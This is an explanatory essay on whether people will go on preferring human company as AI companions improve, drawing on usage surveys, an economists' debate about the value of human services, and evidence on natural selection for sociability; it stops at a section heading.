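# Will people go on preferring other people as AI companions improve?

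## The question, and how many people keep company with AI

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance, even if it wasn't built for that. Some companies sell chatbots designed for this, with names and invented personalities, but far more people confide in ChatGPT or another general assistant. Most people still choose other people as friends, partners and carers, but until now they have had little else to choose from, and AI companions are getting cheaper and better every few months.

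In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the economics of advanced AI with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell of Stanford and the research group Epoch. They had been asking what would stay scarce once machines could do nearly all work. One candidate was the human touch, assuming that people like dealing with people. Patel then asked what AIs might come to want. Imas saw no reason why an independent AI would prefer to deal with humans, and then asked whether humans would go on preferring one another. Imas had often heard that they would not, because people were merely unused to the technology and would in time "see an AI therapist as a superior product". Imas gave a counterargument, called the question complicated and declined to make a prediction.

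The economists cared about the answer because it affects how much paid work will be left for people. It also affects who marries, who has children, who looks after the old, and what values people will hold in later centuries.

### What it means to prefer humans

The claim that people prefer humans may be about what people do, such as whom they ring after a bad day or how they spend an evening. This behaviour is easy to count, but preferences are hard to infer from it. A widower may talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake, and an office worker may spend all day among colleagues for the salary.

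The claim may instead concern what people value when quality is equal. In this strict sense, preferring humans means choosing a person over an AI because they are human, even when the AI does as well on everything else. Imas gave the example of a machine that could do all of a doctor's tasks, including telling the patient the diagnosis. A patient has the preference if they would still pay more to hear it from the doctor. Choosing the doctor because doctors make fewer mistakes doesn't count, since that patient will leave when the machine makes fewer. Experimenters try to isolate the preference by showing people the same thing twice, once attributed to a human and once to an AI. The extra value people give to the human version is called the human premium.

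Preference can also mean what people would endorse on reflection. Many smokers wish they did not smoke, and someone could likewise spend every evening with an AI companion and think it a poor way to live. A June poll by the Pew Research Center (2026) hints at such a gap. Younger American adults were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of those under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them out of loneliness. Among adults of all ages, 39% thought chatbots did such people more harm than good and 19% thought the reverse, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). The poll shows that a young generation can take up a technology quickly and still think poorly of it, but the users and the pessimists may be different people, so it does not show anyone acting against their own judgement.

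These meanings differ in practice. If people spend an hour a day with AI that they would otherwise have spent with friends, their behaviour has changed, which is displacement. But they might still choose a friend every time one was free.

### How a preference can fade

Suppose that in 2076 far fewer people prefer human company than do today. Several quite different histories could have led there.

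Individuals might have changed their minds. A woman who finds the idea of an AI confidant repellent at forty might try one during a divorce, get used to it, and no longer object at sixty. Researchers can detect this change only by following the same people for years.

Another possibility is that no individual changed, but new cohorts differed from old ones. A woman of forty keeps her distaste for AI companions until she dies, but her grandchildren never acquire it. The change would then depend on cultural transmission, in which people learn preferences from others through three channels. Vertical transmission goes from parents to children. A boy whose parents keep chatbots away from the dinner table, and explain why, may grow up to do the same. Oblique transmission comes from other adults and the media, as when a girl watches a television series that treats the heroine's AI boyfriend as normal.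 Horizontal transmission passes between peers. If everyone in a class of fourteen-year-olds takes their quarrels to a chatbot, a newcomer soon does so too, whatever the parents think. Parents pass on a preference once a generation, while a habit can spread through a school in a term.

In a third history, the makeup of the population shifts through selection, because some kinds of people leave more successors than others. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind and children want what their parents wanted. For example, a population might be split evenly between women who prefer human company, who average 2.2 children, and women who are indifferent, who average 1.8. If this gap (a fertility differential) lasts and every child takes after its mother, the preference spreads from 50% of the population to about 73% in five generations. If the birth rates were reversed, the preference would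 shrink just as fast.

That result could easily change, though. If one in five of the children raised with the preference drop it when they grow up, its share falls from 50% to 44% in one generation, despite the extra births. The outcome therefore depends on both family size and retention, the share of children raised in a community who stay in it as adults. If the preference comes from genes rather than upbringing, the outcome depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

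Finally, the preference could stay just as common while the people who hold it lose influence. Even if nine in ten people in a country want human nurses, its hospitals may have none if the other tenth own the hospitals. Opinion polls would miss this because they count everyone equally, regardless of their influence in the market.

### How many people use AI this way

Estimates for 2026 of how many people keep company with AI range from 4% of American adults to a third of the young people in a survey of 16 countries. Much of the difference arises because pollsters counted different things.

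The broadest count of American adults is in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina. In May 2026 it surveyed 4,031 adults who use the internet, and classed 27% of them as AI companion users. To qualify, a person had to use a language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini and to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

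- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

The list includes amusement, so someone who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in March could count as a companion user in May. Only 20% of companion users had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those are about 5% and 2% of all online adults.

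Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) used narrower questions. In February, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys therefore disagree much less than their headlines do. In both surveys, around one American adult in twenty reports going to an AI for company. The share who ever talk to one about their lives is several times larger.

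How attached these people are is another matter. Of Elon's companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 15% called the relationship more complicated than that, and 53% said it was not a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% not at all. The survey also asked whether they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends and family:

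| Would rather talk with | Share of AI companion users |
|---|---|
| Friends and family | 59% |
| Both valued similarly | 27% |
| AI | 11% |
| Don't know | 3% |

Most of these respondents, who already use AI in personal ways, prefer humans. In the same survey, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, but only 11% would rather talk to it than to friends and family. So at least 28% feel better understood by AI than by most people and still don't prefer it to friends and family. This suggests a preference for humans, but the evidence is weak, because "most people" doesn't mean friends, and friends also offer things besides understanding, such as practical help and a shared past, which the question doesn't control for.

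The share meeting Elon's definition also varied with age, from more than a third of online adults under 50 to fewer than a fifth of those over 50. We cannot tell from one survey whether today's younger adults will keep their higher rate as they age, or whether it reflects their stage of life and will fall.

The largest survey of young people comes from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The journalist Matthew Gault (2026) described the results in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Gallup questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online, in 16 countries. Some 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Gallup counted companionship separately from asking AI for advice, which 68% had done, so its measure is narrower than Elon's seven purposes. But it left respondents more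 room to decide what a companion is, and people of different ages and countries may not mean the same thing by it. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

If 93% of the young people surveyed have a strong friendship in person, only 7% lack one. Even if all of that 7% had an AI companion, 26% of the sample would have both, which is nearly four in five of the companion users. Most companion users, then, are not turning to AI because they lack a friend. They did report more loneliness than the others, but Gallup's researchers warned that the survey could not show whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use led to loneliness, or something else led to both.

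A second youth survey found a similar share. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, polled adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, and more than a third had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they opened up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

### What forecasters expect

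*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues, asked 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations to forecast the spread of AI. One question was what share of American adults would say they use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The median expert expected 15% by 2030, about two and a half times the level at the time of the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the forecasts for 2040 as 30% from the experts and 20% from the public, and describes AI companionship as still a niche habit.

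The forecast's starting point, about 6% of adults every day, looks high beside Pew's figures. If 10% of adults *ever* use a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% ever do for companionship, about half of them would have to do it daily for the forecast's figure to be right. The forecast's category is wider than Pew's two, which may explain part of the difference. But doubt about the 6% makes the forecast of growth to 15% less trustworthy. The forecast is also not about preference, since 30% of adults could talk to an AI every day in 2040 even if nearly all of them would rather have talked to a person.

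### A popular service that went bankrupt

A platform can also have many users and still fail as a business. Investors valued Character.AI, which runs a platform where people chat with AI characters, at $1 billion in 2023, but the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it said it had "a large and engaged user base" but could not generate enough cash to support the business. It had also faced lawsuits from families whose children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform. The costs of those lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company told the court that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

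In early December a buyer won the Character.ai platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal included 21 million user accounts, so the bid comes to about $1.50 per account.

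It doesn't follow that people have tired of AI company. AI companions also don't depend on firms like this one. Of the companion users in Elon's survey, 8% had used Character.AI in the past six months and 83% had used ChatGPT. People also pay for ChatGPT as a tool for work and study, so the makers of general assistants can supply companionship as a by-product without needing to make money from it.

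### Four views of what comes next

Some people expect human company to become more valuable as machines make other things cheap. People would then spend more of their income in what Imas calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. Others expect natural selection to protect the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a mate and have children, an argument Imas put to Patel. A third group disagrees with both and expects AI companions to weaken the preference, in adults who get used to company that is always available and never bored, and in children who grow up with it. Still others, including Patel and Trammell, suspect that the preference could survive in most people but have little economic effect, because most of the wealth would end up with people who would rather accumulate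 more than spend it on human company.

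## The view that human company gains value as machines get cheaper

In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, though Americans eat no less. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent a growing share of their income on manufactured goods and later on services, where the new jobs appeared. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects advanced AI to do the same to most of what people now buy.

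If AI makes goods cheap, the same salary buys more, so people are in effect richer. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on things for which demand grows faster than income, since someone with two good coats rarely wants ten. Imas thinks many of those things will come from the relational sector, which includes art and luxury crafts but also the work of nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, waiters, clergy and fitness instructors. By Imas's count, care, education, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

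A machine cannot take over this work without removing part of what the buyer wants. Because an hour of a nurse's attention still takes an hour, its price rises relative to that of factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually use it to explain why schools and hospitals cost so much. Imas sees it as good news because it keeps money going to human workers.

Imas argues that the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages, will not fall to nothing, because people will keep moving their spending towards work where it matters that a human does it. The share may well fall, though, and Imas does not claim that workers as a whole will do better. Imas also limits the forecast to rich countries. Poorer countries have grown by making goods for rich ones, and AI could take that business away.

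### What the spending data show

When food got cheap, workers could have left the land for two reasons. People might have spent less on food because its price had dropped (a price effect), or they might have wanted other things because they were richer (an income effect). Imas relies mainly on income effects. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate the two with postwar data from 39 countries. In their model, income effects accounted for over 73% of the predicted movement of jobs between sectors. Imas gives the figure as over 75% and applies it to the movement that actually happened, which is a slightly stronger claim. An earlier study by the economist Timo Boppart gave the two effects roughly equal weight. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fixed link between income and price effects in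 Boppart's model.

Even if they are right, the long rise of services doesn't show that people want more human contact as they get richer. The three sectors they used, agriculture, manufacturing and services, are too broad to show this, since services include both cloud-storage subscriptions and haircuts. When they split services up, they found that demand for some responded to income much more than demand for others.

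Household spending offers more direct evidence. In 2025 the top fifth of American households by income spent an average of $159,512, 4.2 times the bottom fifth's $37,935, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Imas, using 2022 data in which the ratio was 4.3, reports that the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment, education and other spending with a strong human element.

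Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for Texas, averaged over two years ending in 2023, give weaker support. The top fifth spent 4.6 times as much as the bottom fifth on eating out, 2.6 times as much on housing, and seven times as much on alcohol. So restaurant spending rises with income, but not much more steeply than total household spending does nationally. Some of the alcohol money went to bars, but the rich also buy more good wine to drink at home, which involves no company. And part of a restaurant bill pays for ingredients and rent rather than a waiter.

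Some evidence suggests that these shifts in spending affect the job market. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2020), in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, find that the sectors which gain most from rising incomes rely heavily on high-skilled and low-skilled workers. This effect explains about half of the growth in low-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016. But low-skilled jobs include warehouse work as well as nursing home work, and the worker's company is part of what people pay for only in the nursing home.

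Imas's favourite example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to automate, and the company spent years trying to run its cafes with fewer people and more machinery. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer. Only the notes need a person, so customers may have missed the comfort as much as they missed the baristas.

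### Why anyone would pay for a person

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines did every task better than people, and describes three limits to automation. The first comes from comparative advantage. Leaving people idle would be wasteful, so they would still do the tasks at which they were least far behind, though perhaps for wages too low to live on. The second is moral and applies where people believe that a human ought to decide, as when a judge passes sentence. The third kind, "preference limits", is the relevant one here and arises when buyers care about how something came about as well as about the result.

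Susskind gives different kinds of reasons for such a preference. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it. Chess fans like to watch people push against human limits. Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still play once a computer could beat the world champion, but long after IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. A dying patient may want someone who feels for them, whereas a machine might only recognise that they are suffering.

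Susskind thinks these preferences are conditional. Shoppers once dealt with friendly cashiers and now use automated checkouts, because most of them just wanted to pay and leave. A patient who likes human doctors may still give them up if a machine's diagnoses become good enough. Tastes could even reverse, and people might value a piece of music because no human could have written it.

Imas adds that demand for human work might never run out because people want what others cannot have, and that desire is harder to satisfy than hunger. In experiments Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. A later experiment with art prints suggested that people see anything made by AI as endlessly reproducible,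 however many copies exist.

Imas's account of why the demand keeps growing is mostly about rarity and status, so it fits a bespoke suit better than a friend. A sought-after tutor may be worth more because other families can't get one, but few people enjoy an evening with their brother more because he turned someone else away. The wish for company might also grow with income, but the exclusion experiments are not evidence that it does.

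### How a mild taste for people can take over a budget

Trammell has supplied the neatest argument for Imas's side, although Trammell rejects its conclusion. It appears near the start of Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in March 2026. Suppose people buy only two things, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L), and that their wellbeing u is

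u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The term e^−K shrinks towards zero as K grows, so machine goods can add at most 10 points of wellbeing and human services at most 1. Someone with no human services could still reach 10 of the possible 11 points. The first bit of machine goods is also worth ten times as much as the first bit of human services, so the assumed taste for people is very mild.

Now let machines multiply while the number of workers per person stays fixed. Prices settle in proportion to what one more unit is worth to buyers, since otherwise they would buy more of one thing and less of the other. One more unit of machine goods is worth 10e^−K, and one more unit of human services is worth e^−L. With L held at 1, the formula gives these results:

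| Machine goods per person (K) | Worth of one more unit of machine goods | Worth of one more unit of human services | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.37 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between K = 4 and K = 8, the quantity of machine goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 55. Total spending on machine goods therefore falls sharply, and nearly all spending goes to people. The same happens with any other function for machine goods that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.

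The formula also makes human services a luxury at any one moment, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on them. In Trammell's example, the average person has a budget of 1, and there are 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of human services per person. Someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human services. As a budget grows without limit, the share spent on human services rises toward about five sixths. Imas sees a weaker form of this pattern in household data.

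However, the amount of human service is the same in every row of the table. The person who devotes 99% of their spending to it gets no more of a nurse's or a singer's time than the person who devotes 9%, because human company has become more expensive relative to everything else.

### New goods keep arriving

Trammell doubts that machine goods will ever hit such a ceiling. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have applied the same formula to songs on one side and horses, cheese and yurts on the other. Since people can only use so many horses, and a song always takes a singer the same time, the economist would have predicted that the Mongolians' descendants would spend nearly all their income on singers. They now spend almost nothing on singers, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and spent their money on those.

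To allow for invention, Trammell replaces the fixed 10 with a ceiling N that rises as new goods appear:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

If N grows in step with K, an extra unit of machine goods keeps its value. With L again at 1 and N equal to K, the share of spending on people is 1/(1 + K), which is 50% when K is 1, 10% when K is 9 and 1% when K is 99. So as K grows, spending on people becomes a negligible part of the budget, whereas the same mild taste for people made it dominate in the first version. The outcome depends on whether invention keeps up with production.

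Trammell compares being human to a brand such as Coca-Cola. The original Coke made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, although the company can limit supply as it likes and many people are fond of the brand. If rivals had only produced more and more 7Up, drinkers would have tired of it and paid ever more for a Coke, but rivals brought out hundreds of different drinks. Trammell suspects that being human will likewise command some premium, but not enough to hold off new products. Trammell says sport and chess may be exceptions, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers that play it better.

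Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison because most of the relational sector consists of ordinary jobs with a human part, such as a doctor's. Once machines do the paperwork, the human part is what remains to sell. Trammell has accepted that if medicine and cafes count as partly relational, the sector's share may have risen over the centuries, even though singers' share did not. But hospitals grew because they could cure people, and we can't tell from their payroll how much of the bill patients would pay for the human part alone.

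The two also disagree about what we can learn from today's rich. Imas points out that billionaires, who can afford anything, still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers that nobody could have predicted how a modern American on $40,000 a year spends money from how a medieval lord did, even if both were equally rich on paper, because the American can buy so many things the lord had never heard of. Imas replies that today's billionaires, unlike the lord, have plenty of machine-made alternatives to turn down. That is a fair distinction, but it covers only alternatives that already exist, and a companion better than any now on sale is the sort of new good Trammell has in mind.

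In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, so economic growth by itself should raise labor's share of income. But that share has fallen, and Hubmer's explanation is that technology pushed it down. Trammell takes this to mean that new uses for capital appeared faster than people tired of the old ones. Imas told Patel that some of the measured fall may come from changes in accounting. Labor-intensive goods and services also aren't necessarily relational, since the labor counted includes supply-chain workers whom customers never meet.

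A measure of how much more people would pay to keep a human in each job would settle the argument, but Imas told Patel that nobody has one. Cars replaced horses because travellers only wanted to get somewhere. Imas said the forecast fails unless, in enough jobs, customers care enough about having a human and not only about the result.

### Human company takes time

Trammell's other objection is that human company, even if it were free, would still take time, and everyone has the same 24 hours in a day. Many passengers prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and Trammell thinks the rich ones would not take the Uber even if it were free. As films, games and AI companions improve, spending an hour with a person means giving up something better. Trammell suggests that people have fewer children partly because raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was, while other ways to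 spend an evening have improved.

In the formula for this, L is no longer a quantity of services. It is the share of a person's time that they spend with people, and N is the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

A life spent wholly with people is worth 1, and one spent wholly on machine goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). If the second value is 0.9, it is best to spend all one's time with people, and if it is 1.1, it is best to spend none with them.

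People don't switch that suddenly. The formula produces a sudden switch because it gives the thousandth hour with people the same value as the first. But someone who has spoken to nobody for a week values an hour of conversation more than someone at the end of a long family Christmas does.

The following variation is my own illustration, not Trammell's. If the value of time with people is the square root of L, so that the first hours count most, and machine goods are so plentiful that e^−K is practically zero, then wellbeing is (1 − L)N + √L. It is highest when one more minute with people is worth the same as one more minute with machines, so 1/(2√L) = N, or L = 1/(4N²).

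| Quality of machine goods (N) | Best share of time with people | In a 16-hour waking day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 1 hour |
| 5 | 1% | 10 minutes |

Time with other people now shrinks without ever reaching zero, though ten minutes a day is very little. Each doubling of N cuts the time by three quarters. Some time always remains because the square root makes the first moments of company almost infinitely valuable. If those moments had an ordinary, finite value, a good enough machine would again reduce the time to zero. Trammell's threshold therefore depends on how much a little human contact is worth to someone who has none, which we can't learn from either formula.

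Friends often watch films together or drive to the coast, but both versions also assume that time with people is time away from machine goods. If a friend makes any film a tenth more enjoyable, the friend adds 0.1 to a film worth 1 and 0.5 to a film worth 5, so better films make the friend *more* valuable. Trammell has considered a similar effect, noting that modern sound equipment makes concerts more fun. But if robots become indistinguishable from people in what they can do, Trammell sees no reason why new technology would not improve robots' company by as much. An AI that laughs in the right places could also make the film a tenth more enjoyable. The friend would then keep an advantage only with someone who wants human company because it is human.

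### What spending does not measure

Nearly all of this concerns what people buy, but most friendship, love and family care is unpaid. If a man stops seeing a therapist because he has joined a choir and made friends there, the relational sector shrinks even though he has more human company. If a widow's children move abroad and she hires someone to sit with her, the sector grows. A large relational sector in 2076 could mean that people value one another more than ever, or that they have fewer friends and are paying for substitutes.

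Higher prices also can't increase the supply of friendship as they might the supply of nursing. Higher wages draw people into hospital work, but a busy friend doesn't come to dinner because dinners have become scarce. Both friends also have to choose the evening over their alternatives at home. Trammell's time formula is the less encouraging of the two, but it is the better guide here because it counts an hour with a friend whether or not money changes hands.

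Spending figures also don't measure what the company is like. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier (2026) accepts Imas's forecast and fears it. The closest precedent Collier finds for a world that runs on relationships is the court of Louis XIV, where aristocrats had wealth without work and used connections to get more. The duc de Saint-Simon, who left the best-known memoirs of that court, spent much of his life in disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. The parallel fits Imas's theory uncomfortably well, because the theory depends on people wanting what others can't have. It would be weaker if machines supplied everyone's needs, because people who disliked the company could leave more easily than courtiers, who depended on those above them for land and office.

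## The view that natural selection favours people who want people

Imas's forecast depends on people continuing to want one another's company, and Imas gave Patel an evolutionary reason to think they might. Imas compared two kinds of people. One kind takes whatever does the job best, so they talk to an AI if it is the better listener. The other kind feels something close to moral revulsion at handing that part of life to a machine. Imas thought the second kind was clearly more likely to find a mate and have children. If their children tend to share the feeling, it becomes more common with every generation.

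Imas added that even if many people now became indifferent to human company, selection might leave their descendants wanting it more than people do today. Imas cited the geneticist David Reich, an earlier guest of Patel's, for the view that humans are still "buzzing with natural selection".

Natural selection can spread a preference for human company only if people differ in that preference and children inherit it to some degree. Those who have it must also have more children than those who don't, for long enough to matter.

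### Which preference would spread

People clearly differ in how much they want human company, as the answers to Elon University's survey showed, but it matters which kind of company they differ about. Imas had just been discussing AI therapists, and someone who likes an AI therapist may still marry and have four children. The therapy might even help the marriage last. Patel doubted that Elon Musk much minds whether his future engineers are humans or AIs, and Trammell pointed out that Musk "manages to reproduce fast as well".

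An AI companion reduces someone's chances of having children only if it replaces a partner, or the social life in which people find one. Selection would therefore favour wanting a human partner, and perhaps human friends. It would do little to strengthen the preference for human nurses, teachers and baristas, who make up much of Imas's relational sector, unless the same disposition makes people want both human spouses and human nurses, which is plausible but untested.

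AI companions are also too new for anyone to have followed users through their childbearing years. Researchers have instead studied traits that may resemble a preference for people, mainly extraversion (how outgoing and assertive someone is) and loneliness. These are rough substitutes, since an extravert might be just as happy chatting to a machine.

### Whether sociable people have more children

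The best evidence comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men once had to take tests for military service. At 17 to 20, each man talked to a psychologist for 20 to 30 minutes and received a score from 1 to 5 for "social maturity", a mix of extraversion, responsibility and independence. Peters (2025), in *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes*, followed 651,790 of these men until they were at least 39. Among men with the lowest score, 38% had married and 37% had no children, compared with 75% and 10% among men with the highest score. The average number of children was 1.37 in the lowest group and 2.03 in the highest.

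The pattern also held between brothers, so family background doesn't fully explain it. Some of it reflects the men's success at work. Men with the lowest score had 0.20 fewer children than men with the middle score, but only 0.09 fewer after Peters adjusted for income and education. Also, a responsible, independent recruit could score quite well without liking company much.

In *Reproductive behavior and personality traits of the Five Factor Model*, Jokela, Alvergne and colleagues found that among 15,729 Americans, extraverts of both sexes had more children. But the participants described their own personalities at an average age of 53, and raising children may have changed their personalities.

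The link is less reliable elsewhere. The Ache of Paraguay do little to limit family size, and *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache, a Natural-Fertility Population* reports that more extraverted Ache men had more children. But none of its 12 tests of links between personality and evolutionary fitness was statistically significant. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *New study finds conscientiousness linked to higher reproductive success worldwide*, describes an analysis by Janko Međedović of 22,635 people in 17 countries. Extraverts had more children in Thailand and fewer in Algeria and Tunisia. Conscientiousness was the only trait that went with larger families in every country where Međedović found a link between the two. The survey measured extraversion with only two questions, which would blur any real pattern but would not by itself reverse it between countries.

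The links can also change over time. Jokela (2024), in *Birth-Cohort Effects in the Association Between Personality and Fertility*, studied Americans born between 1914 and 1974. People who were more open to new experiences had fewer children, and this gap widened steadily from the older cohorts to the younger. If such people are also the first to try AI companions, selection may already be working against the kind of person who would use them. But that is a guess, and the link may change again, since it changed so much across 60 years of births.

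Abdellaoui, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Life without sex*, studied 405,117 British adults aged 39 to 73, about 1% of whom had never had sex. Those who had never had sex had fewer visits from friends and family and felt lonelier than the others. Genetic differences associated with never having had sex overlapped with those associated with low extraversion and with childlessness among people who had had sex.

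Surprisingly, the genetic differences associated with never having had sex were also associated with *less* loneliness. Perhaps people who suffer more from being alone try harder to find someone. That would support Imas's argument, because needing people would then help to produce descendants. It would also mean that AI companions could interfere by relieving the loneliness that makes people look for a partner. But the same genetic differences were associated with higher intelligence and more education, and Abdellaoui and colleagues could not establish what caused what.

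### How much children inherit

Researchers estimate heritability in two main ways. Some compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Others measure common genetic variants in many people and calculate how much of the variation in a trait those variants predict. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, put the heritability of personality at 30–60% from twin and family studies but only about 10% from common variants.

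The gap between heritability estimates from twins and those from common genetic variants is just as wide for social traits. *Loneliness, Depression, and Genetics in the Elderly* cites an estimate of 48% for loneliness from adult twins, whereas *Elucidating the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation* gives 4.2% from common variants. *Genetic underpinnings of sociability in the general population* gives 6% for sociability, based on 342,461 British adults' answers to four questions.

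The DNA studies miss rare variants and effects that depend on combinations of genes. Short questionnaires also measure the trait badly, which lowers the estimate further. Twin studies can give too high an estimate because they count effects of gene combinations that parents don't reliably pass on. The figure that matters for selection probably lies between the two estimates.

Schwaba and colleagues also report that growing up in the same household does little to make people alike in personality. If wanting human company is part of temperament, parents pass it on mainly through genes. But Imas described something closer to a moral conviction, which parents might well teach. Communities with many children could spread such a conviction much faster than a temperament could spread through genes.

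### How fast selection could work

Animal breeders have a simple formula for predicting how selection changes a trait, called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, which is how far the parents' average differs from the average of their whole generation, counting each parent once for every child. h² is the heritability, and R is the response, which is how far the children's average moves from that generation's average. If the parents average 10 cm taller than their generation, and the heritability of height is 0.8, the children will average 8 cm taller than that generation. The other 2 cm came from things like diet, which the children don't inherit.

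Preferences have no natural unit, so researchers usually measure them in standard deviations. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the average wish for human company rose by one standard deviation, someone who wants it more than 84% of people do today would be typical.

The following two cases are illustrations, not forecasts, and both assume a heritability of 0.3 and 30 years per generation. In the first, people who want human company have slightly more children, and the selection differential is 0.1 standard deviations. The average preference for human company then rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 33 generations, or 1,000 years.

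In the second case, the 30% of people least drawn to humans have no children, and everyone else has the same number. The parents' average attraction to humans is then about 0.5 standard deviations above that of their whole generation. The response is 0.15 standard deviations per generation, so the same shift takes about 200 years.

Since the true heritability is uncertain, the results for other values are worth having too:

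| Heritability | Years for a shift of one standard deviation if S = 0.1 | Years if S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 120 |

The first case is close to what researchers have observed. If family size rises evenly with the Swedish scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, then Peters's figures imply a selection differential for men of a little under 0.1. In the second case, AI companions would have to affect who becomes a parent much more strongly than personality does now. Even among the Swedes with the lowest score, 63% had children.

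The equation also assumes that the world stays the same while selection acts. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* shows how badly this assumption can fail. Natural selection strongly favours women who have their first child early, and the age at first birth is partly heritable. Yet in the late twentieth century, women in Europe and the United States had their first children later and later, because education and work changed faster than genes could.

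Measurements of DNA also suggest slow change. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people. Such a score adds up many small genetic effects associated with a trait. Several average scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation across 30 years of births, and some of that change may reflect emigration or who volunteered for the study. Scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. If a taste for company is associated with success at school or work, this selection pressure could partly offset the one Imas describes.

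So selection is probably too slow to protect the preference by 2076, which is less than two generations away. Imas's argument applies better to what people will want in 2500, if they still have children the way they do now.

### Selection might not favour sociable people

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, of UNSW Sydney, leaves open which way selection will go. He published a paper on AI and human evolution in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* and summarised it for general readers in the Live Science article *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. AI could alter human nature without anyone intending it, much as people once turned wolves into dogs. When wolves began to hang around human camps some 30,000 years ago, people chased off or killed the jumpier ones, and the descendants of the rest became tame.

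Brooks compares people and computers to two species that help each other, and warns that such partnerships can turn parasitic. Social media began as a useful way to keep in touch, but now takes up time that many users need for sleep and for one another. People who can resist such distractions might leave more descendants. Brooks suggests that AI companions could make our descendants warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or more solitary and less lonely without human company. Brooks admits that all this is speculative.

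Imas's argument implies the first of these outcomes. The second would require people who don't miss human company to have at least as many children as those who do, which is hard to imagine while most children are born to couples.

### Having children without a partner

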